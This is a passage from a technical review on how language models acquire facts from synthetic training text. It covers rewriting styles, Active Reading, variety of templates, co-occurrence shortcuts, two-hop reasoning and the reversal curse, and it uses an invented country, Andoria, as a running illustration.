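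> Velm and Copperton have both been the seat of Andoria's parliament. Velm lost it in 1921, when a flood left the members without a hall.

A document that mentions 20 things has 190 pairs of them, so the supply of different texts grows much faster than the length of the document. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and data sets, summarizes the main result in a report on its own rewriting experiments. Paraphrases of a small corpus soon stopped helping, whereas EntiGraph's results improved log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the amount of text gave the same gain. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* that EntiGraph did worse than synthetic questions and answers but generalized better. EntiGraph's texts discuss relations and need not contain a scene or a character.

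In *New News* (2025), the model writes questions about a news item and works out its implications, then trains on both. From the sentence about parliament, it might infer that an ambassador who arrived in 1925 would have gone to Copperton to address the assembly. An implication like this puts a person in a situation, which makes it slightly closer to an event narrative. O'Neill and colleagues cite the study as earlier evidence that varied restatements help a model do more than recite a fact.

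Active Reading leaves the choice of form to the model. Lin and colleagues ask it to propose ways of studying a particular document, then have it apply each of them separately. For a passage of history, it might propose a timeline:

> Before 1921: parliament meets in Velm. 1921: a flood destroys the assembly hall, and parliament moves to Copperton.

Paraphrase, self-testing, analogy and links to related facts are among the other strategies. Lin and colleagues tested the method on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and on questions about companies' financial filings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on text generated from the relevant documents, using about 4 billion words for each method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the financial results limited to questions that mainly require finding information:

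| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general instructions | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, instructions describing the test | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| No further training, but document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

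The synthetic sets were equally long, so length does not explain why Active Reading did best. Gains from paraphrases stopped early and gains from questions and answers levelled off later, but scores with Active Reading were still rising at 4 billion words. Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is its greater diversity. The scores are for all the strategies together, so there is no separate result for stories or any other form. Some strategies also add material, such as analogies, that a paraphrase would not contain. On the full set of financial questions, which includes reasoning, the trained model scored only 26.8 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent for the original model with the document in its prompt.

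### How different styles compare

Hugging Face researchers came closest to testing story form in rewriting. They had a small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrite educational web pages in nine new styles, including one called "narrative". For each style, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of rewritten and original pages totaling about 21 billion tokens, then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

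In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report that the four highest-scoring styles were mathematical problems (15.31), tables (14.83), FAQs (14.45) and tutorials (14.30). All four beat DCLM, a strong collection of filtered web text, which scored 13.77. According to Hugging Face, narratives, articles, commentaries, discussions and explanations did not beat DCLM.

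Narrative rewriting may still have improved on the original educational pages, despite scoring below DCLM. Those pages scored only 11.82 without rewriting, and Wikipedia-style rewriting raised the score to 13.14, which was also below DCLM. The benchmarks test general abilities, not whether a model has learned the facts in the rewritten pages. Niklaus and colleagues also caution that better data is different from data that better matches the benchmarks' format. However, all nine styles, including narrative, scored below DCLM on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose how a description of an everyday activity continues and where stories might have been expected to help most.

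Within a single style, variety of wording seemed to matter. When Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of similar size for mathematical problems, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68 per cent of the time. Yet SmolLM2's texts were better training data. The researchers attribute this to Qwen 3's repetitiveness: 115 of its 1,000 texts had the same opening, while SmolLM2's most common opening occurred only three times. But SmolLM2's earlier training had included rewriting tasks, which may also explain the difference. Across the models they examined, the link between rigid formatting and poor results was also weak (a correlation of −0.29).

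Hugging Face found that mixing several styles, several rewriting models or both produced roughly average results, never significantly better than the best single combination of style and model. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared each of Hugging Face's four best styles with a mixture of the other three. They measured how well the trained models predicted many kinds of text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Tables alone beat the mixture of the other styles by 0.0039 on average, and tutorials alone by 0.0038. Frequently asked questions alone did worse than the mixture, by 0.0226. They did not test a story style. In a related experiment, they deleted one type of line from all the rewritten texts, and deleting prose did more harm than deleting lists, tables, headings or code.

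Rephrasing documents and changing their format may also improve different abilities. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that does both. Removing the format changes lowered scores for world knowledge by 4.6 per cent, while removing the rephrasing lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.0 per cent. If this pattern holds more generally, a set of stories might improve a model's handling of ordinary language more than its recall of facts.

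Rewriting can also harm factual knowledge. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, the Portuguese study, researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B to rewrite documents in WRAP's four styles, then trained models further on all four versions together. Rewriting educational documents raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, to 41.0. Rewriting poorer documents raised it by only about 0.5, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from having more unique text. But on general knowledge, the model trained on unmodified educational documents scored higher than the one trained on rewritten versions, at 48.2 against 44.8. The paper suggests that rewriting may have distorted some facts. These results come from single runs, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model did not benefit reliably from rewriting.

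### Why variety helps, and when it slows learning

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied the problem in a simplified setting. Each fact was a pair of arbitrary tokens, and the model had to produce the second token after the first. The pair appeared in a sequence of 50 tokens, and the other tokens were filler from a simple random process. Ten templates generated the filler, and they could differ in which filler tokens tended to follow one another, in where the pair appeared, or in both. The researchers taught small models 100 facts and varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared, from one to nine. They then tested each fact in the templates in which it had not appeared during training.

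Every model eventually recalled the facts in familiar templates, but this took longer when each fact had appeared in more templates. The delay was slight if only the position of the pair varied. With some kinds of template, models trained on each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in an unfamiliar one, however long they trained. Models trained on more varied templates started behind but later overtook them. When training time was short, an intermediate amount of variety worked best.

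Stories about Copperton would vary both the surrounding words and the position of the fact, so they could do worse than a repeated plain statement after brief training and better after long training. An experiment comparing the two at a single point in training might favour either. The filler in these sequences has no meaning, though, so they cannot show whether a plot relevant to the fact makes it easier or harder to learn than a random plot.

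The models' architecture can represent the facts in a form that works in any template, but training on too few templates did not produce that form. The researchers traced the failure to the combination of two layers, one that turns tokens into numbers and one that turns the model's final numbers into predictions. Replacing both with the layers from a model trained on more varied data helped. This may be related to Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied biographies of some people improved recall for others.

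Models also take time to learn facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies in which no attribute follows from another, so its tests measure recall and not reasoning. Behnia and colleagues reproduced its finding that factual learning happens in stages, using much smaller models. They also found that when either the filler or the facts were more complex, the models learned both later. A model might therefore need more training to learn facts from a story with an intricate plot, even if the story states them clearly.

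Variety also affects how well a model keeps what it has learned. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when it had learned each fact from one repeated statement, and 46 per cent when it had learned each fact from 24 varied examples.

How well the model retained earlier facts depended mainly on whether the later training texts were varied. In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. When the later texts were repetitive, accuracy on the first fact was 9.0 per cent if the model had learned it from a repeated statement and 7.8 per cent if from varied examples. When the later texts were varied, the figures were 47.8 and 44.2 per cent. A model could therefore learn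 about Copperton from excellent stories and still lose the ability to answer questions about it after repetitive training on something else.

Some of the lost facts remained at least partly in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact retained 69 per cent of its increase in log-probability from training.

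### What the rewriter adds

The gains from rewriting might come from distillation, in which one model learns from another's knowledge and reasoning, rather than from variety of wording. Rewriters do add information that is missing from the source. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, Llama added that the student had interned with a real US senator. The Active Reading prompt in *EVE* (2026), a paper about a language model for Earth observation, contains instructions to apply a study strategy to a document and output only the result, but none to keep to the document's facts.

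Still, the biography experiments show that variety can help without such additions. Reordering six sentences requires no language model, and the template sentences contain only the six attributes. In the Active Reading experiments, Llama 3.1 8B could answer only 7.4 per cent of the Wikipedia questions before training, so a rewriter with similar knowledge could have supplied few of the answers from memory.

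Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most rewriting styles, using a rewriter larger than about 1 billion parameters did not produce better training data. This suggests that the rewriter's knowledge is not the main benefit. For example, training on mathematical problems written by Gemma 3 1B led to an average benchmark score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for problems from the 27-billion-parameter version. But the benchmarks were general, and a larger model's extra knowledge might matter more in a test of particular facts.

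Roberts and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in next-word prediction:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens from rewrites, and T the number of original tokens available. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, which depends on the mixture of original and rewritten text. F is a penalty for repeating the original text, and it is zero until that text runs out. The researchers included the computing power used for rewriting when they calculated the best value of R.

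In one set of experiments, original text was plentiful and the rewriter was SmolLM2-1.7B, which had been trained with more computation than any of the new models. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent for the smallest training runs to 32 per cent for the largest, which trained a 22-billion-parameter model. With that share, the large model scored 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for a model trained only on original text. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, after about a tenth as much training computation, so the rewriter's ability did not set an upper limit on the new model's.

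The other experiments used a rewriter with almost no outside knowledge. For each size of model, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens of original text. They then taught it to rewrite using 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best result from originals alone. As computing power increased from enough for 3 passes through the original text to enough for 24, the best share of rewrites for the largest model rose from 13 to 71 per cent.

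So rewriting can help even when the rewriter knows little beyond the source. Here it mainly replaced repetition, since models trained only on the originals began to overfit when the budget exceeded three passes, meaning they fit the training text so closely that they predicted new text worse. The benefit was smaller for questions and answers, where the largest model did better without rewrites until the budget exceeded six passes.

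In mathematics and programming, the rewriter's knowledge probably does matter. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had learned from specialized mathematical texts and code that were better than anything in the original web pages. In the largest runs, models trained only on its rewrites had a loss of 0.80 on mathematics and 0.53 on code, compared with 1.33 and 1.04 for models trained only on the original pages. *RePro* (2025) suggests that rephrasings by GPT-4o may similarly help a smaller model with tasks that depend on factual knowledge, but make it generalize less well to other tasks.

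A rewriter's reasoning is harder to exclude than its knowledge, because an explanation or a worked consequence can use only facts from the source and still spell out an inference the trained model would otherwise have to make. O'Neill and colleagues' version without worked consequences closed most of the gap between stating a fact and using it, so the rewriter's inferences were not essential there. A story usually needs more additions than a paraphrase, so a fair comparison for a hundred stories like Mira's would be a hundred plain texts with the same added details and as much variety in wording and order.

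## Words that occur together and facts stated indirectly

Paraphrasing a statement keeps the same names together. Every paraphrase of "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" contains "Andoria", "Copperton" and some word for a capital. A model can therefore learn to produce "Copperton" whenever the other two words are present, without learning how the city and the country are related. Co-occurrence, the tendency of two words to appear in the same passage whatever their relation, is enough for a correct prediction.

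The shortcut sometimes gives wrong answers. A model may name Toronto as the capital of Canada instead of Ottawa because "Toronto" appears very often with "Canada". Zhang and colleagues take this example from earlier research, including *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, by Kang and Choi (2023). In 2024, Zhang's team ran an early controlled test of whether the wording of training texts encourages the shortcut.

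### Plain statements and colouring puzzles

Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. They wrote two sets of training texts about these 40 facts. One set expresses each fact in ten plain statements, some with the country first and some with the city first. The other identifies the city only through an attribute that lasts for a single passage:

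> Northbridge is colored in red. Salton is colored in blue. Copperton is colored in green. Greystone is colored in yellow. The capital city of Andoria is colored in green.

The colours and the three other cities change from passage to passage, so a model that does not know the capital can only guess among four colours at the last word. To do better, it must connect Andoria with Copperton. Learning to produce "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" would not help.

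Andoria and Copperton occur together unusually often across the whole set of such passages. Copperton is in every passage about Andoria's capital, whereas each of the other 19 cities would be in about one in six if the choice were random. Zhang and colleagues say the passages contain no statistical co-occurrence, because the other cities appear alongside Andoria too, but that is true only within a single passage. The colouring puzzle differs in that a model can't reduce its error on the final word just by repeating the city that usually accompanies Andoria.

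To distinguish the shortcut from knowledge of the fact, Zhang and colleagues define two ratios. Here *h* is the subject (Andoria), *r* the relation (capital city), *t* the right answer (Copperton), *t′* another answer of the same kind, and ¬*r* the relation with "not" added:

Comparison ratio = p(*t* | *r*, *h*) / p(*t′* | *r*, *h*)

Negation ratio = p(*t* | *r*, *h*) / p(*t* | ¬*r*, *h*)

Suppose two models give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

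| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "Northbridge" after the same words | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Comparison ratio | 400 | 200 |
| Negation ratio | 1.03 | 30 |

Both models give the right city a much higher probability than other cities. But Model A gives "Copperton" nearly the same probability whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, as one would expect if it relied only on the words "capital" and "Andoria".

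After training on plain statements, Llama 3 8B looked like Model A. Its comparison ratio was 13.6 and its negation ratio was 0.003, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means a ratio of 1. After training on the indirect passages, the figures were 2.1 and 3.4, so the model preferred the right city much less strongly but responded to "not". The negation ratio is weak evidence by itself, because a model might have stored the relation and still fail to respond to a "not" inserted into a sentence it has seen many times. Tests that require the model to use the fact are more informative.

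### Large gains, and a flaw in the multiple-choice test

The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly with five solved examples in each prompt. The comparison questions ask, for instance, which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, so guessing would be right about half the time. The two-hop questions ask which animal a country's capital is famous for.

| Test | Plain statements | Indirect passages |
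|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Comparison of two animals | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-hop question | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The gap remained with a larger model. Llama 3 70B answered 35.0 per cent of the two-hop questions after training on plain statements and 91.2 per cent after training on indirect passages.

The multiple-choice result is much weaker than it looks, because two of the three templates for the indirect passages are themselves multiple-choice questions. They ask for the capital, list four cities and end with the correct letter. The third template is a colouring puzzle. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues note that training on such questions brings the multiple-choice score close to 100 per cent and makes it meaningless. They also used that score to select the learning rate and number of training passes for each set of texts.

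The two-hop result is harder to dismiss because no training text linked a country with an animal. But practice with questions may have helped, and Zhang and colleagues do not report results for the colouring puzzles separately. There were also only 20 different two-hop questions, one for each country.

The advantage was smaller for real facts. Zhang and colleagues used the same indirect templates for MQuAKE-T, a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B answered 27.4 per cent of the multi-hop questions before training, 61.3 per cent after training on the original statements and 74.6 per cent after training on indirect passages. For the 70B model, the figures were 49.7, 77.9 and 85.7 per cent. The difference may be smaller partly because the 8B model could answer 81.3 per cent of the single-fact questions before training, which left less for it to learn from either kind of text.

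### Resetting the upper layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To find out which layers held the new knowledge, Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights one layer at a time, starting from either the first layer or the last, and noted when accuracy fell.

After training on plain statements, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. After training on indirect passages, both depended on the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers store which words occur together, which is enough to answer direct questions, and that the lower layers store the fact in a form the model can use for reasoning.

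They also propose that plain statements teach the usable form poorly because learning stops before the lower layers have changed enough. Once a model has learned to produce "Copperton" from the surrounding words, almost no prediction error is left to correct.

Their remedy, active forgetting, removes part of what the model has learned and then repeats the training. They finetune on the plain statements, restore the original weights in the upper two-thirds of the layers, and finetune on the same text again. The reset brings the error back while keeping the changes in the lower layers, which can then learn more. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of correct answers:

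| Training | Invented facts, two-hop | MQuAKE-T, two-hop | Wikipedia articles, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 38.8 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Lower layers only | 40.5 | 59.6 | 30.1 |
| Active forgetting | 51.2 | 66.2 | 33.0 |

Active forgetting closed less than a quarter of the gap between plain statements and indirect passages on the invented facts. On Wikipedia articles, the only ordinary prose in the experiment, the gain was about two points. Training only the lower layers did not help, apparently because those layers can learn the shortcut too. Where a change occurs in the network is therefore not a reliable sign of what kind of knowledge was learned.

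### Knowing a fact and using it in later experiments

No known study from 2025 or 2026 replicates the result with indirect passages. Several newer experiments examine the same failure, mostly in open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and offer different explanations.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found evidence that learning stops too early. They taught models biomedical facts as questions and answers. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6 per cent of the facts but answered only 12.4 per cent of the questions that required chaining two of them. The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent when they copied the representation of an unrelated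 fact. The model evidently contained the needed information, but the information was not reaching the layers that could use it. In failed cases, it stopped spreading through the layers once the model had memorized the facts and the training error was almost zero.

Dai and colleagues differ from Zhang and colleagues on the roles of the layers, though. The useful representations came from both early and late layers, and they worked when copied into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues locate the reasoning in the middle layers, where Zhang and colleagues locate mere co-occurrence.

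Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, suggests that finetuning stores a fact as a word to produce, while the next step of reasoning needs the representation the model forms when it reads that word. For example, a model might be taught that a woman is now a citizen of Japan and then be asked for the head of state of her country. After ordinary finetuning on a statement and six paraphrases, the model answered about 30 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for facts it had learned before finetuning. Finetuning did not bring the model's representation of "the country of citizenship of" followed by her name any closer to its representation of Japan. When Shi replaced the phrase's representation with the one the original model forms on reading "Japan", accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test roughly doubled in Qwen2.5. Training the model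 to form the right representation on its own raised accuracy on the full test to 71 per cent.

This may explain why colouring puzzles work. In a puzzle, the model reads the name "Copperton" and must match it to a description, while a plain statement such as "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" trains the model to produce the name. Neither Shi nor Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation. Shi's results also count against a remedy from Dai and colleagues, which trains a middle layer to resemble a later one. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two small Qwen models in their experiments, but in Shi's test of Qwen2.5-7B it scored 23 per cent, against 30 per cent for ordinary finetuning.

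The strictest test is in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024). They taught models pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. To teach the models to combine facts, they also included questions about other people that required combining two such facts. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Forcing the model to store the first fact in lower layers than the second did not help, although it would need them in that order.

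Accuracy rose above zero when both facts were in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suspect that "Russ" then becomes a direct cue for "Showing", since the two names appear together. If so, co-occurrence can help a model answer multi-hop questions as well as hinder it, though the model may not be reasoning through Hay.

Plain statements can also support inferences that draw on what a model learned in pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) report in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can say which language people speak in his city. When Balesni and colleagues paired an invented fact with a real one, models answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. Models have the most difficulty combining two new facts that they learned separately.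 *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that a model taught invented biographies almost always failed to give the birthday of a person's friend, even when it could correctly name the friend and give the birthday of that friend by name.

Other research casts doubt on the sharp contrast between co-occurrence and knowledge. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorize which points in a large network were directly connected. The models' representations reflected how far apart points were in the whole network, even when those points had never appeared together. Models also trained to find some of the routes could find others they had never seen in full. Memorizing pairs of neighbours was thus enough to produce knowledge that no single pair contained. However,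 the points were abstract symbols, and for large networks the training had to include each connection in both directions.

The number of times two names occur together also does not by itself determine what a model learns in pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts by how many passages contained both the subject and the answer. Between checkpoints, models forgot some facts with more than 1,000 such passages and learned some with ten or fewer.

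### Would stories have the same advantage?

Stories often identify things indirectly, as "the capital" or "the town where her brother worked", so they might teach facts better than plain statements do. This is only a hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues used puzzles and exam questions, with no characters or plot.

Mira's bus ride would be a poor test of it. In that story, "Copperton" comes shortly after "the capital" and "Andoria", so a model could learn the same shortcut as from a plain statement, with a bus and some rain in between. A closer match to the colouring puzzle would mention several cities and make a later word depend on which of them is the capital:

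> Mira took the bus to Copperton, Jonas took the train to Velm, and Petra got a lift to Salton. On Friday a letter came with the seal of Andoria's capital on the envelope. Their mother knew it was from Mira before she opened it.

In other stories, Jonas or Petra would go to Copperton and the last name would change. Few ordinary stories are built like this. Most indirect references in fiction leave out the alternatives, and some never make clear which place they mean. Slocum and colleagues found that removing vague references to a fact improved their documents. This does not conflict with the results from colouring puzzles, because those puzzles contain everything needed to work out the capital.

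A story might have a different advantage if it put two related facts in one document, for example by having Mira arrive in the capital and go to see its famous lion. Balesni and colleagues' more successful experiment also put both facts in one document, but always in logical order, and they found that unrelated text between the facts could lower accuracy. A story would usually have plenty of such text. And if the benefit came from a direct link between "Andoria" and "lion", it would not extend to other things the model had learned about Copperton from other documents.

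The consequences in a story may have similarly narrow effects. Shi tested a method that adds practice questions, written by another model, that use each new fact in reasoning. It improved results only on questions whose answers were already in the training text. By analogy, a story in which Mira needs a ministry stamp might teach a model where to get stamps without helping it work out where Andoria's foreign embassies are.

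Direct questions would be a poor test of this, since all three of Zhang and colleagues' models scored 95 per cent or more on them after either kind of training. Even for facts learned in pretraining, recall is a poor guide to whether a model can use them in a new task. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and labelled places accordingly, so that Paris and Munich would both be "crab". They finetuned models on some of the places and tested whether the models could label the rest. Success depended less on how well a model could already name the continents than on how easily a simple classifier could read them from its internal activations. The same kind of classifier could show whether a country's capital is easiest to read from a model's activations after training on stories like the one about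 the letter, stories like Mira's bus ride, or plain statements.

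## Order of mention and the reversal curse

The reversal curse matters when choosing between stories and plain statements because the form of a text affects which name comes first. A model trained on "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" may do no better than chance when a user asks which country has Copperton as its capital.

### The original experiments

Two groups independently reported the problem in September 2023. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random. Texts about 30 celebrities always put the name first, and texts about another 30 always put the description first. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, which gave the model a chance to learn that such facts can be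 reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order in which it appeared.

After finetuning the largest version of GPT-3 on these texts, the researchers tested it with new wordings. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

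The 50.0 is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. That can't explain the 0.0 beside it, where the answer is only a name. The model also gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so there was no sign of even a weak association. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama model failed in the same way, and a larger set of 40,000 documents with 100 wordings of each fact didn't help.

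Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent of these pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

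This is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiment. The researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had trained on, and they included only pairs that it had already answered correctly in one direction. That selection alone would produce some gap. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The likely reason is that texts about famous people usually mention the celebrity before the parent.

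### What next-word training leaves out

The explanation begins with the loss. For each token in a text, the loss includes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, given everything before it. If A and B are single tokens, the loss on the text "A is B" is:

L = −log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

Reducing the last term raises the probability of B after "A is". Answering a reversed question requires a high probability of A after "B is", but no term in the loss contains that probability. Reducing the term −log p(A) makes the model more likely to begin a text with A, whatever B is. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, and later theoretical work starts from the same argument.

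In probability theory the two directions are linked, because p(A | B) equals p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B). Training doesn't force a language model to satisfy this equation. The model computes each probability separately, based on the preceding text, so its answers in the two directions can be inconsistent.

A missing term doesn't prove that the reverse direction must fail, because the model uses the same weights for both predictions and an adjustment that improves one could improve the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to carry information about B, but that nothing trains the representation of B to carry information about A.

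Mathematical work on very simple models supports this. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traces the failure to an asymmetry that develops in the weights during training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a one-layer model in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The model's weights amount to a table of scores, with a row for each possible answer and a column for each name in the question. Training on countries and their capitals raises the score of the right capital in each country's column. In the columns for capitals, every country ends up with the same score, so the model can only guess which country is right. The proof assumes that each name is one token, that the model always gives equal attention to the name and the relation, and that it represents "capital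 of" and its reverse as exact opposites. Larger models meet none of these conditions exactly, but the result matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

### Variety doesn't help if the name always comes first

Allen-Zhu and Li were the other group to report the problem in 2023. In a companion to their study showing that varied biographies helped greatly, they reversed the questions by asking the model to name a person from some or all of the six attributes.

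Accuracy was almost zero, however varied the biographies were. It stayed there even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name, and even when the original training included reversed questions and answers about half of the people. Larger models and data sets of up to five million people made no difference. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before first mentioning the person's name.

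One of the failures is especially relevant to stories. In some biographies, the full name came at the start of every sentence, as in this example:

> Mira Voss was born in Velm. Mira Voss studied law. Mira Voss works for the ministry.

Here "Mira Voss" comes after "Velm" and "law", so the text contains the order needed to answer a reversed question. The model still couldn't find the name from the attributes, probably because it could predict the second and third "Mira Voss" by copying the first, which left almost no error for training to correct. If so, the text before a name's first appearance matters most, and later repetitions add little.

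The same asymmetry appears in GPT-4's memory of a novel. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave it sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. With the Bible, it found the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. A model that writes out intermediate steps can sometimes replace a backward question with forward ones if it has learned something to use as an index.

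### Recognizing an answer that the model can't recall

The curse is also weaker when the question supplies the missing name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that tested Active Reading, finetuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities for *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They then asked both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages. The open-question scores measure how much of the right answer appeared in the reply:

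| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 86.1 | 31.4 |

After training with names first, the model could almost never produce a name from a description, but it chose the right name from four options 78.3 per cent of the time. The options let it start from each name and recall the matching description. After training with descriptions first, its multiple-choice score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, even on questions it could answer without options.

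Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they told Llama 2 and Vicuna models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, the subject of that fact was a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases. A model trained only on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" can't recall the description from the name, so starting with "Uriah Hawthorne" doesn't help. The tendency may come from pretraining, since 76.9 per cent of sampled English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name had a person's name in the subject. Training for longer or adding practice questions about other invented people didn't remove the tendency.

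These results show that the curse is only a failure of recall. The model has stored a link between the name and the description, and it can use that link in either kind of question if the prompt contains the right starting point. A multiple-choice test could therefore hide the effect of word order when comparing stories with statements.

### Training a model to fill in the missing name

If the curse comes from a term missing from the loss, adding that term should remove the curse. Lv and colleagues tested this with GLM, a model that can train either on next-word prediction or on filling in blanks using the words on both sides. They finetuned it on facts about invented celebrities, always putting the name before the description. Given a description, the 2-billion-parameter version produced the right name 88 per cent of the time after training on blanks and 0 per cent after next-word training.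 For the 10-billion-parameter version, the figures were 74 and 0 per cent. The facts and models were the same in each comparison, so the training objective must have made the difference.

They then adapted the method to Llama, which normally uses only the preceding words. During finetuning, they let the model use words on both sides, removed 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained it to restore them. Half of the training steps still used ordinary next-word prediction so that the model could still write. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to 68 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 72 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. But the method didn't significantly improve exact-answer accuracy when the training texts put descriptions before names and the model had to produce a description from a name. On reversed mathematical problems, where the model had to work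 back from an answer to an unknown quantity, it raised accuracy only from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for the necessary ingredient in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. One of their methods keeps next-word prediction but puts a copy of each fact with a gap in it before the complete version:

> The capital of ____ is Copperton. The capital of Andoria is Copperton.

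The model trains only on the second sentence. When it predicts "Andoria" there, it has already processed "Copperton", so the loss now includes a term for Andoria given Copperton. The researchers compared this with a model that fills in blanks directly. In both cases, training also included many other facts in both directions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to reversed questions about facts that appeared in only one direction:

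| Data | Filling in blanks | Next-word training with gapped copies | Either method, but never removing the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

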